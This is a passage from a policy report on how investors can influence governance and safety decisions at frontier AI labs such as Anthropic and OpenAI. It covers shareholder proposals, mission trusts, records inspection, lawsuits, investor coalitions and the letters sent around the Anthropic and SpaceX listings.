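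The investor will do better to ask for something the backer controls. Amazon and Microsoft offer other companies' AI models to their cloud customers, and each can decide what safety evidence to require first. A resolution could request a report on those requirements, on what the company checked before its last investment in a lab, and on whether its contracts give it access to safety tests. Amazon could publish all but the confidential details without Anthropic's agreement. The request would also create a record for use in the next funding negotiation, when Amazon has more influence than as a passive holder.

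Alphabet is a weaker route for shareholders who want to influence Anthropic, because Alphabet's founders can defeat any proposal. Alphabet has more direct power over Google DeepMind, which it owns outright, so shareholders concerned about that lab should ask Alphabet about its own models.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can file, and when

Class A shareholders can vote at Anthropic's first annual meeting as a listed company if they own shares on the record date. Filing a resolution takes longer. An investor with at least $25,000 of stock, or 302 shares at the $83 offer price, must hold it for one year. Anthropic scheduled trading to begin on 19 November 2026, so someone who bought that day will meet this requirement on 19 November 2027. A buyer with at least $15,000 must wait until November 2028, and one with only $2,000 until November 2029. Someone who held voting stock before the listing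 may argue that the earlier period counts. The SEC's staff no longer settle such questions, so that holder should get legal advice and, if possible, Anthropic's agreement.

Buyers from the first day of trading will therefore probably miss the 2027 meeting and aim for 2028. Their ability to file for that meeting depends on when Anthropic sends its 2027 proxy statement. Sending it on 23 April would normally put the deadline for 2028 proposals at 25 December 2027, giving these buyers about five weeks to file. If Anthropic sends it before 18 March, the deadline would pass before they qualified. Anthropic could also change the deadline by moving its meeting substantially, and the SEC could abolish the rule before then.

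An investor that qualifies can request a report or a policy, but it can't tell the trust whom to elect. One practical proposal is for the board to publish the terms of each outside safety review, including what evidence the reviewer saw and what Anthropic removed. Another is for the company to report the founders' votes separately from everyone else's, so that the independent vote wouldn't have to be estimated. On current figures, either proposal would need about 21% of the total vote to show that half of the independent votes were in favor.

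## Appealing to mission guardians, inspecting records and suing

A shareholder resolution is a request to the board, and at Anthropic and OpenAI a mission guardian chooses most or all of the board. An investor who loses a vote or has no voting rights can write to that guardian. Delaware law also lets investors, even those with non-voting shares, inspect company records and sue directors. SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta have no mission guardian, so only the founders have power over their boards.

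### Writing to Anthropic's trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors but do not manage the company, so a letter to them should ask for something within their power. Their most useful power may be their access to information. The lawyers who designed the trust explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may sometimes refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

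Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report on automated research. An investor could ask the trustees to read the missing passages and say publicly whether they think Anthropic was right to remove them. Their answer would give shareholders a second opinion on the redactions without revealing anything to competitors.

The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. An investor can therefore write to them about money as well as safety, for instance about what a serious accident would cost shareholders.

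No published rule obliges the trustees to reply. The trust agreement lets groups of shareholders enforce the trust if they have held a large enough stake for long enough, but Anthropic has not published the percentage or the period. This right would help only if the trustees broke the trust's terms, and choosing a director whom an investor dislikes does not break them.

The trustees who will read the letter include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Both were appointed in 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment in January. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. If so, a complaint that directors approved a release without seeing the risk report may carry more weight with the trustees than a technical argument about the model.

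### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation's directors can replace the company's whole board. But Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard study of mission guardians, that all but one of these directors joined the company's board at the restructuring. An investor who appeals to the Foundation will therefore mostly reach people who also sit on the company's board.

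The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the exception, because they cannot also be a director of the company. The committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair is therefore the best person to receive a complaint about safety.

The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, benefits all of humanity, and it does not include investors' returns. On safety and security, the company's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A letter to the committee would therefore do better to identify a model, the danger and the measure the investor wants than to discuss the share price, which would give the committee nothing to act on. OpenAI has not published the committee's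 full powers, so an investor could also ask how often the committee has delayed or changed a release, though it owes investors no reply.

OpenAI's shareholders other than the Foundation cannot appoint directors, but holders of two thirds of their votes can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months. At the restructuring, these shareholders held 74% of the shares, including Microsoft's 27%. Microsoft therefore had about 36% of their votes, assuming one vote per share. The rest had about 64%, just short of two thirds, so no removal could succeed without Microsoft. The Foundation could also fill the empty seats immediately with people of its choice. Later funding has changed these percentages, but Fried and Reiter reasonably conclude that the removal power is weak.

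### What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation because it is a Delaware charity with large operations in California. They agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring on several conditions:

- the Foundation keeps the power to appoint every director of the company;
- the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security;
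- the Foundation keeps its safety committee, which can veto the company's actions on safety and security;
- most of the company's directors are independent of its management.

According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints or fails to remove directors who act against the mission. In principle, they can also intervene if the safety committee neglects its work. Anyone can write to them, including an investor two layers away from the company, and a letter costs almost nothing.

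But these officials represent the public, so they have no reason to pursue a shareholder's financial complaint and no duty to report back. They may also do little about a valid complaint. Fried and Reiter doubt they have the will, the means or the political influence to police OpenAI effectively. An investor can make their work easier by naming the condition OpenAI has broken and attaching the evidence. They could easily check a claim that the chair of the safety committee has joined the company's board, but would need a long investigation to assess a claim that OpenAI is moving too fast.

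The conditions may change before OpenAI lists. Fried told Fortune that if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to relax the conditions (Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). An investor who wants to keep the safety committee's veto should write to the attorneys general before OpenAI makes that request. They have no comparable role at Anthropic, because its trust is not a charity.

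| Recipient | What it can do | What it must consider | Duty to answer an investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Elect and remove four directors; request information | Profit, the mission and the people affected | None published; large long-term holders can enforce the trust's terms |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | Appoint and remove all company directors; block some major transactions | The mission | None |
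| The Foundation's safety committee | Require safety measures; halt a release | The mission | None |
| Delaware and California attorneys general | Intervene if OpenAI breaks their conditions | The charity's purpose and the public interest | None |

### Inspecting a company's records

None of these recipients has to answer, but the company must let shareholders see some of its records. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder with a single share can demand them, and there is no minimum holding period. A pension fund that invested through a venture fund would have to persuade that fund to make the demand.

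A shareholder needs a proper purpose to inspect records, meaning one reasonably related to its interest as a shareholder. Valuing the shares qualifies, as does investigating wrongdoing if the shareholder has some credible evidence of it. Disagreement with a decision is not enough. In 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to give a Disney shareholder records about the company's opposition to a Florida law on teaching about sexual orientation, partly because he had shown no sign of wrongdoing. An investor who merely thinks a lab released a model too early would probably be refused too.

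In March 2025 Delaware narrowed what shareholders can see. They can now normally obtain:

- the charter and bylaws;
- three years of annual accounts, shareholder minutes and communications to shareholders;
- minutes of board and committee meetings;
- the materials that directors received in connection with their decisions;
- questionnaires on the independence of directors and officers.

Courts used to order companies to hand over emails when formal records were not enough. A shareholder who wants anything outside the list of formal records must now show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the particular records are essential. If the company never kept minutes, the court can order it to hand over the closest equivalent. The company has five business days to respond before the shareholder can go to court, and it can require the shareholder to keep the records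 confidential.

Shareholders would therefore usually be unable to inspect an engineer's message warning about a model, but a risk report that directors used to approve its release would be among the records open to inspection. This gives investors a reason to ask early that the board formally consider every outside safety review. If the company agrees, a shareholder with a proper purpose can later find out what the directors read.

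Board records can matter a great deal in court. After listeria linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people in 2015, a shareholder obtained records that showed no regular board discussion of food safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let his suit against the directors proceed because he had plausibly alleged that they had made no effort to oversee the company's most important risk. A lab whose board had no system for hearing about dangerous models would face a similar claim. But most frontier labs have committees and risk reports, and directors who run a poor system in good faith are much harder to sue than directors who have none.

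Texas law normally lets SpaceX shareholders inspect the company's records only if they have held their shares for six months or own 5% of the company.

### The public benefit statement

A Delaware public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years, without their having to ask, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. OpenAI Group became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its first statement should arrive by October 2027.

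The statement's weakness is that the board chooses the standards and then judges the company against them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly said that Anthropic's governance as a whole gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

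Investors should therefore try to influence the standards before the board adopts them. They could propose, for example, that the company count how many of its most capable models had an outside review before release, and how many releases it delayed for safety reasons. Once one statement includes such a figure, shareholders will notice if the next omits it.

### Who can sue over the balance, and what it costs

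If the statement suggests that directors have neglected the mission, shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of the people affected. Those people cannot sue in their own right, because directors owe their duties only to the company and its shareholders.

The plaintiffs in a balancing suit must together own at least 2% of the shares if the company is unlisted, as Fried and Reiter note. For a listed company, Delaware law sets the minimum at 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

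Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to a news report carried by the Brazilian site Ubirata Online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) values Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private round, and Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) values it at $1.5 trillion at the listing. The table treats all shares as equally valuable.

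| Company | Value | 2% of the company | Stake needed to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unlisted | $852 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic before listing | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million, or 24,097 shares |

Listing cut the minimum stake an investor needs to bring a suit at Anthropic by a factor of almost 10,000. At OpenAI, even 17 venture funds that had each invested $1 billion would together fall slightly short of the required stake. In practice, only OpenAI's largest backers could sue, and one of them, Microsoft, has commercial contracts that it could enforce more easily.

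A balancing suit would probably fail anyway. Under the statute, directors have met their duty if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest and did not make a decision "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The statute sets no weights for the three interests. In Fried and Reiter's example, directors could give profit a weight of 20% and each of the other two 40%, and the reverse would be just as lawful. Delaware courts have offered no guidance on how to balance them. Judges also have good reason not to intervene, since they have no accepted way to decide how much revenue a lab should give up for a slightly lower risk of catastrophe.

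Plaintiffs therefore have a better chance if they challenge whether directors were informed or had a conflict of interest. A plaintiff who could show from board papers that directors approved a model without reading an available safety review would have a stronger case than one who argued that they read it and drew the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's charter protects directors from paying damages over a balancing decision unless they had a conflict of interest, so a successful plaintiff may get no money and could mainly hope for a court order. If a suit costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of raising the share price by 1%, an investor would need $1 billion of stock for the expected gain to cover the cost. Lawyers sometimes take such cases without charging the client, because a court can make the company pay their fees if the suit benefits the company.

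OpenAI's rule on safety and security might support a different claim. Its directors have no competing interests to balance on those issues, so a shareholder could argue that directors who let revenue influence a safety decision broke the charter. No court has decided whether the 2% minimum would apply to that claim.

### Waivers and arbitration clauses

An investor may have signed away some of these rights. Private companies often ask investors and employees to waive inspection rights until the company lists its shares. Delaware courts require such a waiver to be clear, but have not settled its limits. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that sophisticated investors can promise in advance not to sue over certain breaches of directors' duties, if the promise is specific and reasonable. The court would not let that promise protect people who had deliberately harmed the company or its shareholders.

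Whether a shareholder must arbitrate depends on the state of incorporation and on which document contains the clause. A Delaware company's charter and bylaws can't keep claims about directors' duties out of Delaware's courts, so they can't require private arbitration of those claims. A separate agreement that the shareholder has signed might be able to require it. SpaceX, a Texas company, has already put arbitration into its terms. An investor in a private lab should search its purchase agreement for "section 220", "covenant not to sue" and "arbitration" before paying a lawyer to draft a demand.

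### The case against mission guardians

The governance structures at Anthropic and OpenAI exist partly to stop investors from pushing a lab to put profit before safety. If investors learn to push harder, they may weaken that protection, even if the first to do so want more caution. Whether this is a concern depends on how well the guardians protect the mission without investor pressure.

Critics usually say that mission guardians give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter think guardians who answer to nobody may also go too far, hurting investors and achieving the opposite of what they intended. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the first company where they believe it happened.

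Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and put a separate board in charge of its social mission and brand, while keeping control of finance and operations. Nine of the board's eleven seats went to directors who chose their own successors. These directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private for two decades, and the directors sometimes got their way. By their account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected.

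In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licence, because the board opposed sales in the West Bank. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in Israel and the United States. A year later Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new parent then introduced term limits that removed the board's chair and two other guardians, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former guardians are challenging the changes in court.

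Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023. The directors acted partly out of concern for safety, but most of them left, and several safety-minded researchers left later. Fried and Reiter contrast both companies with Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where a trust and a foundation also control a listed company. Hershey's trust needs the profits to fund a school and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs them to fund medical research, so they seldom have reason to fight investors.

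Two failures among three companies are thin evidence for a general rule, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI became less safe after 2023. Fried and Reiter accept that OpenAI's directors may have had other motives, and they do not claim that guardians always fail.

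The two cases also fit the opposite explanation, that the guardians had too little power. Unilever could reverse the board's decision because it controlled the assets, and OpenAI's employees could reverse the dismissal because the company needed them. Under either explanation, an investor who wants a guardian to act should ask for a step that the guardian can complete without the cooperation of the people who object to it. For example, OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a model by its own decision, but the Foundation can't successfully replace a chief executive if the staff walk out.

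### What defenders say, and where investors fit

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in Washington University's law review, blames the owner for what happened at Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the parent company had different motives and faced no legal check on how it treated its subsidiary, so the law should give such owners duties similar to those of directors. The venture firm Variant draws a related lesson in *AI Governance*. It wants labs to adopt missions that a court can measure, such as releasing a frontier model only after a named safety evaluation, and to have guardians who can block a release and whom the company can't remove.

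Anthropic's lawyers defend its trust differently, arguing that AI companies do not yet face the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies, so a lab has to build in some restraint of its own. They call the trust a modest experiment and expect safety and commercial success to support each other. That expectation is convenient, and the trust will matter most when the two conflict.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News an example of such a conflict. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Elon Musk as an owner, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. A lab's board with the same freedom could turn down a rich buyer who planned to abandon safety testing.

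Ordinary shareholders would often choose profit over the mission, which is the strongest reason to worry about giving them more power. The balancing duty protects both, so an investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock could also sue the company for delaying a model. Judicial deference would probably defeat that suit as well as one brought over safety, so it both hinders and helps investors who care about safety.

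Reading board papers or sending trustees evidence gives investors no power to overrule anybody, although profit-seeking shareholders can also do both. A campaign to let shareholders remove guardians would be more dangerous, because whichever side held the most shares would decide. Fried and Reiter favour such a power, and praise the "kill switch" through which a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They admit that it also makes the trustees less able to protect the mission. An investor who wants a more cautious lab should think hard before supporting a similar power at OpenAI.

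### Whether the founders hold the power at Anthropic

The argument over the kill switch began before Anthropic's listing, when AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The founders' special share has since shifted voting power to the founders, who now hold roughly 57.5% of the general vote. If the switch still exists and works through that vote, they can block it and are close to having enough votes to use it themselves. If it required two thirds of the vote, they would need another 9.2 percentage points, or about 22% of everybody else's votes. At 85%, they would need about 65% of the others' votes. Anthropic has not published the actual threshold, which its lawyers said would rise over time.

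Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. The board's membership gives some support to this view. Fried and Reiter list co-founder Daniela Amodei, the company's president, among the four directors the trust had appointed as of April 2026. If she still holds a trust seat and the founders choose the other three directors, founders or their choices hold four of the seven seats. The trustees have the legal power to replace her, but nobody outside knows whether they would use it against the founders.

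For now, an investor should copy the founders on anything it sends the trustees, which makes it harder for either group to leave a request to the other. If the founders refuse, the investor should keep writing to the trustees, because the trust's power can outlast the founders' special share.

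## Acting jointly and speaking in public

A trustee, founder or chair can easily ignore a letter from one fund with a small stake, but the same request from twenty funds is harder to dismiss. Investors can also turn to people outside the company whose money, work or approval the lab needs. Neither step requires a vote, so both remain open to investors in private and founder-controlled labs.

### How investors run a coalition

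Most coalitions have one or two lead investors and a larger group of supporters. The leads write to the company, run the meetings and report back to the others. Supporters sign the letters and contribute contacts, expertise or simply the size of their assets. Before anyone approaches the company, the members agree on one demand and on what each may say in its own name.

Each investor who joins a coalition adds assets but also another opinion on the wording, so the demand tends to weaken until no member objects. This happens quickly on AI because investors disagree even about whether progress should slow down. A lead investor can limit the weakening by writing the demand first and inviting only those who accept it. Members also need legal advice before they start, because competition law can limit what rival firms agree to do. American law can also require shareholders who jointly try to influence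 a company to disclose themselves as a group, although British and EU rules are more permissive.

Coalitions also suffer from free riding, because investors who do none of the work share fully in the benefit. Suppose 20 funds each own $50 million of a company, and a campaign would cost $300,000 and have a 30% chance of raising the share price by 1%. Each fund's expected gain is 0.30 × $500,000, or $150,000, so no fund would pay for the campaign alone, even though their combined expected gain is $3 million. If they split the cost, each pays $15,000. But a fund that stays out saves its $15,000 and still gains if the others go ahead, and if all 20 reason this way, there is no campaign.

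A large holder can break the deadlock. A fund with $150 million in the company expects to gain $450,000, so it would profit from running the campaign even if it paid the whole cost. If a founder's control cut the chance of success to 10%, the fund's expected gain would fall to $150,000 and it would not run the campaign either. Founder control therefore makes it harder to find an investor to lead a campaign, as well as harder to win one.

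### What the PRI's records show

*Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to organise a coalition. It uses the PRI's records of 31 joint projects that began between 2007 and 2015, in which 224 investors from 24 countries pressed 960 listed companies, mainly on environmental and social issues. The average engagement lasted about two years and involved 26 investors, only two of them from the company's own country.

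Until the end of 2009, every member of these PRI projects had the same responsibilities. After a trial period, nearly every project that began from June 2012 had named lead investors and a document setting out leaders' and supporters' duties. According to *Coordinated Engagements* (2021), an earlier summary of the research, coalitions with lead investors averaged 1.4 leaders and 21 supporters. Because the PRI chose the structure, the researchers could compare the two designs without worrying that only the keenest groups had appointed a leader.

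Of the 1,077 engagements with a recorded result, 52.7% succeeded. Having a leader raised the success rate by 23 to 31 percentage points after the researchers allowed for differences between companies and coalitions. In slides on the study, Dimson (2025) describes this as an increase of half. Coalitions did better when the leader came from the target's country, especially where reliable information about companies is scarce. They also did better when the leader had a good reputation.

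Joint action looks even more effective in the same researchers' 2015 study of one large investor. On environmental and social issues, the investor's joint engagements succeeded in 45.2% of cases and its solo ones in 2.8%. Some of that gap may exist because other investors prefer to join campaigns they expect to win.

The 52.7% also includes some fairly easy successes, because many projects counted an engagement as successful if the company's score for policies, disclosure and similar matters went up. Success rates for single projects ranged from 0%, where companies lacked the data investors wanted them to report, to 100% for a project on climate lobbying when there was worldwide support for limiting warming. The subject of a request can evidently matter more than who makes it. Most projects with leaders also took place later, when companies may have been readier to publish such policies,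 although Dimson and colleagues doubt that investors' growing experience explains their result.

Only 90 of the 224 investors had ever led an engagement. Leaders tended to own more of the target company and to have formal procedures for engagement, and investors already leading other engagements were less likely to take on another. Fund managers attracted more client money after successful engagements, and those with experience as leaders attracted more still, so leading can recover its cost. The PRI also lowered investors' costs by doing the research, coordination and monitoring. Even so, only about 13% of its signatories joined any of these engagements.

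For an American lab, these findings favour a lead investor that is American, has a substantial stake and knows enough to question the company's technical answers. Few pension funds meet all three conditions. A fund with a substantial stake could hire experts and share the cost with the supporting investors.

### Coalitions on AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition on ethical AI follows a similar design. It began in September 2022 with 32 investors and $6.9 trillion in assets. The number of investors has since doubled, and the coalition also includes 14 civil society groups. Four asset managers, Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International, lead the investors. The Alliance supplies research from its assessment of 200 technology companies, and members record their progress on a shared platform. Other investor groups can become observers, so that companies do not receive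 the same questions from several groups and cite fatigue.

Since 2024 members have asked companies how they oversee AI and assess its effects, particularly on human rights, as well as asking for AI principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 52 of 76 companies had responded in some way by November 2025 and that 31 had agreed to a meeting. Some companies told the coalition in private that its pressure had prompted or sped up their first AI principles. These statements are better evidence of the coalition's influence than timing alone, but they are reported by the organiser, which doesn't identify the companies.

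The coalition did worst with the companies most relevant to this report. Microsoft gave investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave no more than a brief acknowledgement. Founder control can't fully explain this, because Amazon has no controlling shareholder. Companies that replied only to the World Benchmarking Alliance's researchers had on average twice the revenue of those that replied only to investors, so very large companies may feel less need to answer investors.

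The coalition does not reach private labs directly. It treats AI start-ups as outside the influence of investors in listed shares, and suggests only that these investors advise other campaigns about start-ups. Its requests also do not cover catastrophic risk. A human rights assessment might show that a chatbot harms children, but probably not whether a lab could keep control of its next model. Investors who want outside safety reviews would have to persuade the coalition to add that request or form their own group.

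After three years, the Alliance concluded that investors should escalate more deliberately, for example by going to boards, filing resolutions or publishing the names of companies that do not respond. It names many of those companies in its 2025 report. An investor can publicly name any lab that does not respond, whatever the lab's share structure.

### Who a public statement can reach

When outside shareholders can't win a vote, a public statement has to influence somebody else. The table lists the main audiences.

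| Audience | What it can do | What a useful letter contains |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new shares | Order fewer shares or offer a lower price | A risk that the price may not reflect |
| Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares | Press for changes, advise a delay or leave the deal | A statement in the prospectus that they should check |
| The SEC | Ask for fuller or clearer disclosure | The passage that is missing or misleading |
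| Customers | Write safety terms into contracts or change supplier | Evidence about the products they use |
| Employees | Raise the issue with managers, or leave | A request precise enough to repeat |

Customers and employees can act at any time, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The other three have the most influence just before a listing, when the company needs to raise a large sum from new investors on a set date.

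Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering, so every dollar off the price would have cost Anthropic and its co-founders, who were also selling, about $1.1 billion. The loss from a one-dollar drop a week later would have fallen on shareholders, and Anthropic would have kept the money it had raised. A lower share price still hurts a listed company, which pays staff in shares and may want to sell more of them, but the effect is slower and weaker than that of a lower offering price.

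The charter is also easiest to change before a listing, because the company is already rewriting it for public shareholders and only a few holders have to agree. Afterwards, a founder with most of the votes can block any change that needs shareholder approval.

This influence has limits even at the best moment. If investors order three times as many shares as the company is selling, and funds responsible for a tenth of the orders withdraw, the remaining orders still cover the offering 2.7 times. Underwriters can be liable for a misleading prospectus if they did not investigate it properly, so a precise factual challenge, unlike a general appeal to conscience, creates work for their lawyers. The SEC checks a company's disclosure, not whether the company is safe or worth buying. Its staff usually publish their correspondence with a company some weeks after an offering, and anyone who wrote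 to them can then check whether the staff raised their point.

### The letters about SpaceX

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the SEC on 6 May 2026 to look into accounting concerns at SpaceX, before the company's filing was public.

Eight days later, three public officials wrote to SpaceX itself. Mark Levine and Thomas DiNapoli, the comptrollers of New York City and New York State, oversee public pension money, and Marcie Frost runs CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Together their funds manage more than $1 trillion. According to the NYC Comptroller (2026), they asked for a meeting and four changes:

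- one vote per share, or a date on which the extra votes would end;
- a board with a majority of independent directors, and separate people as chair and chief executive;
- no compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims;
- a committee of independent directors to review deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies.

They argued that the planned structure removed the checks on Musk and left shareholders almost no recourse. They wrote while SpaceX's draft was still confidential, relying on press reports, so the company had a chance to change its terms before publishing them. SpaceX did not make the main changes they wanted. Its public filing kept the shares with ten votes each and the arbitration terms, and Musk remained both chairman and chief executive.

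The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other asset owners, and 16 of its members then wrote to SpaceX. They objected to the unequal voting rights, doubted the board's independence and criticised the loss of shareholder rights under Texas law, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk*. They suggested that better governance might make the share price more attractive and more stable. But they also wrote that they did not doubt SpaceX's ability to attract capital, which showed the company that even its critics expected the shares to sell.

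On 4 June SOC urged prospective buyers to be cautious, and on 16 June it questioned SpaceX's disclosures in a second letter to the SEC. The Danish fund AkademikerPension went further and excluded the company. SpaceX listed that month, and Musk kept control.

The signatories were about as strong a group as American investors can assemble. Large domestic funds led them, and anyone could check their demands against the charter. Their failure suggests that even a well-organised group can't get a founder to surrender control when other buyers are waiting. Of the four changes, the committee on deals with Musk's companies would have required the smallest concession from Musk, so a separate request for it might have had a better chance.

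### The letters about Anthropic

The campaign over Anthropic began with safety concerns, which led SOC Investment Group to ask the company in September to postpone its listing (*SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*).

In mid-October Levine wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to pause the listing until Anthropic had fully and openly answered the concerns about safety, governance and development that the company itself had raised. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), Levine replied that the same caution should govern the timing of the listing. Levine also warned that a safety disaster after the listing could badly damage the share price.

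New York City's pension funds had $330 billion in assets at the end of August, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). Wallstreetcn (2026), citing a CNBC interview with Levine, reported that their exposure to Anthropic was less than $10 million, all through private markets. That is at most about 0.003% of their assets, so Levine had almost no power as an existing holder. But he spoke for a very large potential buyer and, as an elected official, could count on press coverage.

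By 16 October, a day after the press reported the letter, Anthropic had opened a line of communication with Levine, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). Anthropic also announced on 15 October that METR would have the same access as an employee to assess its models' risks, but it was carrying out a commitment from September. The conversation with Levine is the only response that his letter clearly produced, and neither side has announced a result.

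On 21 October, SOC then wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had named as working on the offering, and urged each to postpone it. A bank can advise a delay but can't impose one, and these banks had strong reasons not to advise it. The filing listed $550 million in underwriting fees, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO underwriting discount hits $550 million in SEC filing* (2026) reports. If one bank's share were a fifth, it would lose $110 million by leaving, and a rival would take its place. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were also competing to lead OpenAI's listing, according to Tully (2026), in *A $7 billion horse race*, and a bank that delayed one lab's offering over safety would have had trouble winning the next lab's business.

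Levine repeated his warning at the start of November and added a complaint about weak shareholder rights, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported. On 10 November SOC Investment Group published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. SOC argues more generally that the labs have serious weaknesses in their operations and governance, and that buying shares in or soon after an offering has usually lost money. A pension fund might well accept that argument and wait six months before buying, which would protect its members from a high price but would not make Anthropic any safer.

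Just before trading began, scientists and technologists made a separate appeal, the MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Critics accused the company of retreating from its promises on regulation (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*). The signatories also included Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the movement to speed up AI. Supporters of faster and slower development can agree that a company is untrustworthy, but they are unlikely to agree on what it should do next. The statement also came far too late to affect the terms of the offering, so it was more likely to reach employees, customers and politicians than to change the share sale.

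Nothing in the offering suggests that the letters reduced demand, though the price might have been higher without them. The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its co-founders marketed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final price of $83 was 6% above the top of that range, and investors bought over a third more shares than the sellers had first marketed. Anthropic did not delay the offering, and the founders kept control.

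### Asking for rights or asking for safety

All four changes that the public funds sought at SpaceX in May concerned shareholders' rights, and none concerned how xAI tests or releases its models. At Anthropic, SOC and Levine began with safety, and Levine later added shareholder rights.

Combining shareholder-rights and safety demands can attract more signatories, but the demands may conflict. One vote per share would weaken Musk's control of SpaceX. If Anthropic elected its whole board that way, the founders would lose control and the trust would lose its right to choose four directors. Shareholders who want faster growth could then outvote both the founders and the trust. A coalition that cares mainly about safety should therefore not reuse the SpaceX letter for Anthropic.

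The demand for a delay had a different weakness. A delay helps only if the company uses the time for something specific. A lab that lists three months later with the same tests and models is no safer, and it may raise the money privately in the meantime. Levine asked Anthropic to address its risks fully, but the public accounts of his letter mention no criterion for judging whether it had. Anthropic could have pointed to METR's new access and said that it was complying. By contrast, anyone could check the funds' main demands to SpaceX as soon as the filing appeared, so nobody had to argue about whether SpaceX had refused.

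Shareholders worried about accidents and those worried only about returns can both use an honest account of who has the authority to stop a release and how often they have used it. Such disclosure also takes no power away from a founder or a foundation, so it is probably the most promising demand for a broad coalition.

### What to ask for before OpenAI lists

OpenAI was looking at a listing in 2027, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August. Its draft is still confidential, so it can change its terms without a public retreat. A coalition could choose from these requests:

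| Request | Type | Where anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| State the safety committee's full powers and how often it has delayed or changed a release | Safety | Prospectus |
| Publish an outside review of the risk assessment for the most capable model, with a note of what OpenAI removed | Safety | The published review, at least 30 days before the price is set |
| Disclose any request to the attorneys general to relax the 2025 conditions | Safety | Prospectus |
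| Keep shareholders' present right to file proposals, even if the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8 | Rights | Bylaws |
| Report the Foundation's votes separately from other shareholders' | Rights | Bylaws or a published board policy |
| Let independent shareholders decide on any move to a state with weaker shareholder rights | Rights | Charter |

The list leaves out one vote per share in board elections, because that would end the Foundation's control of the board. It also leaves out a general delay. If the outside review is late, the coalition can ask OpenAI to wait for it, which gives the delay a clear end.

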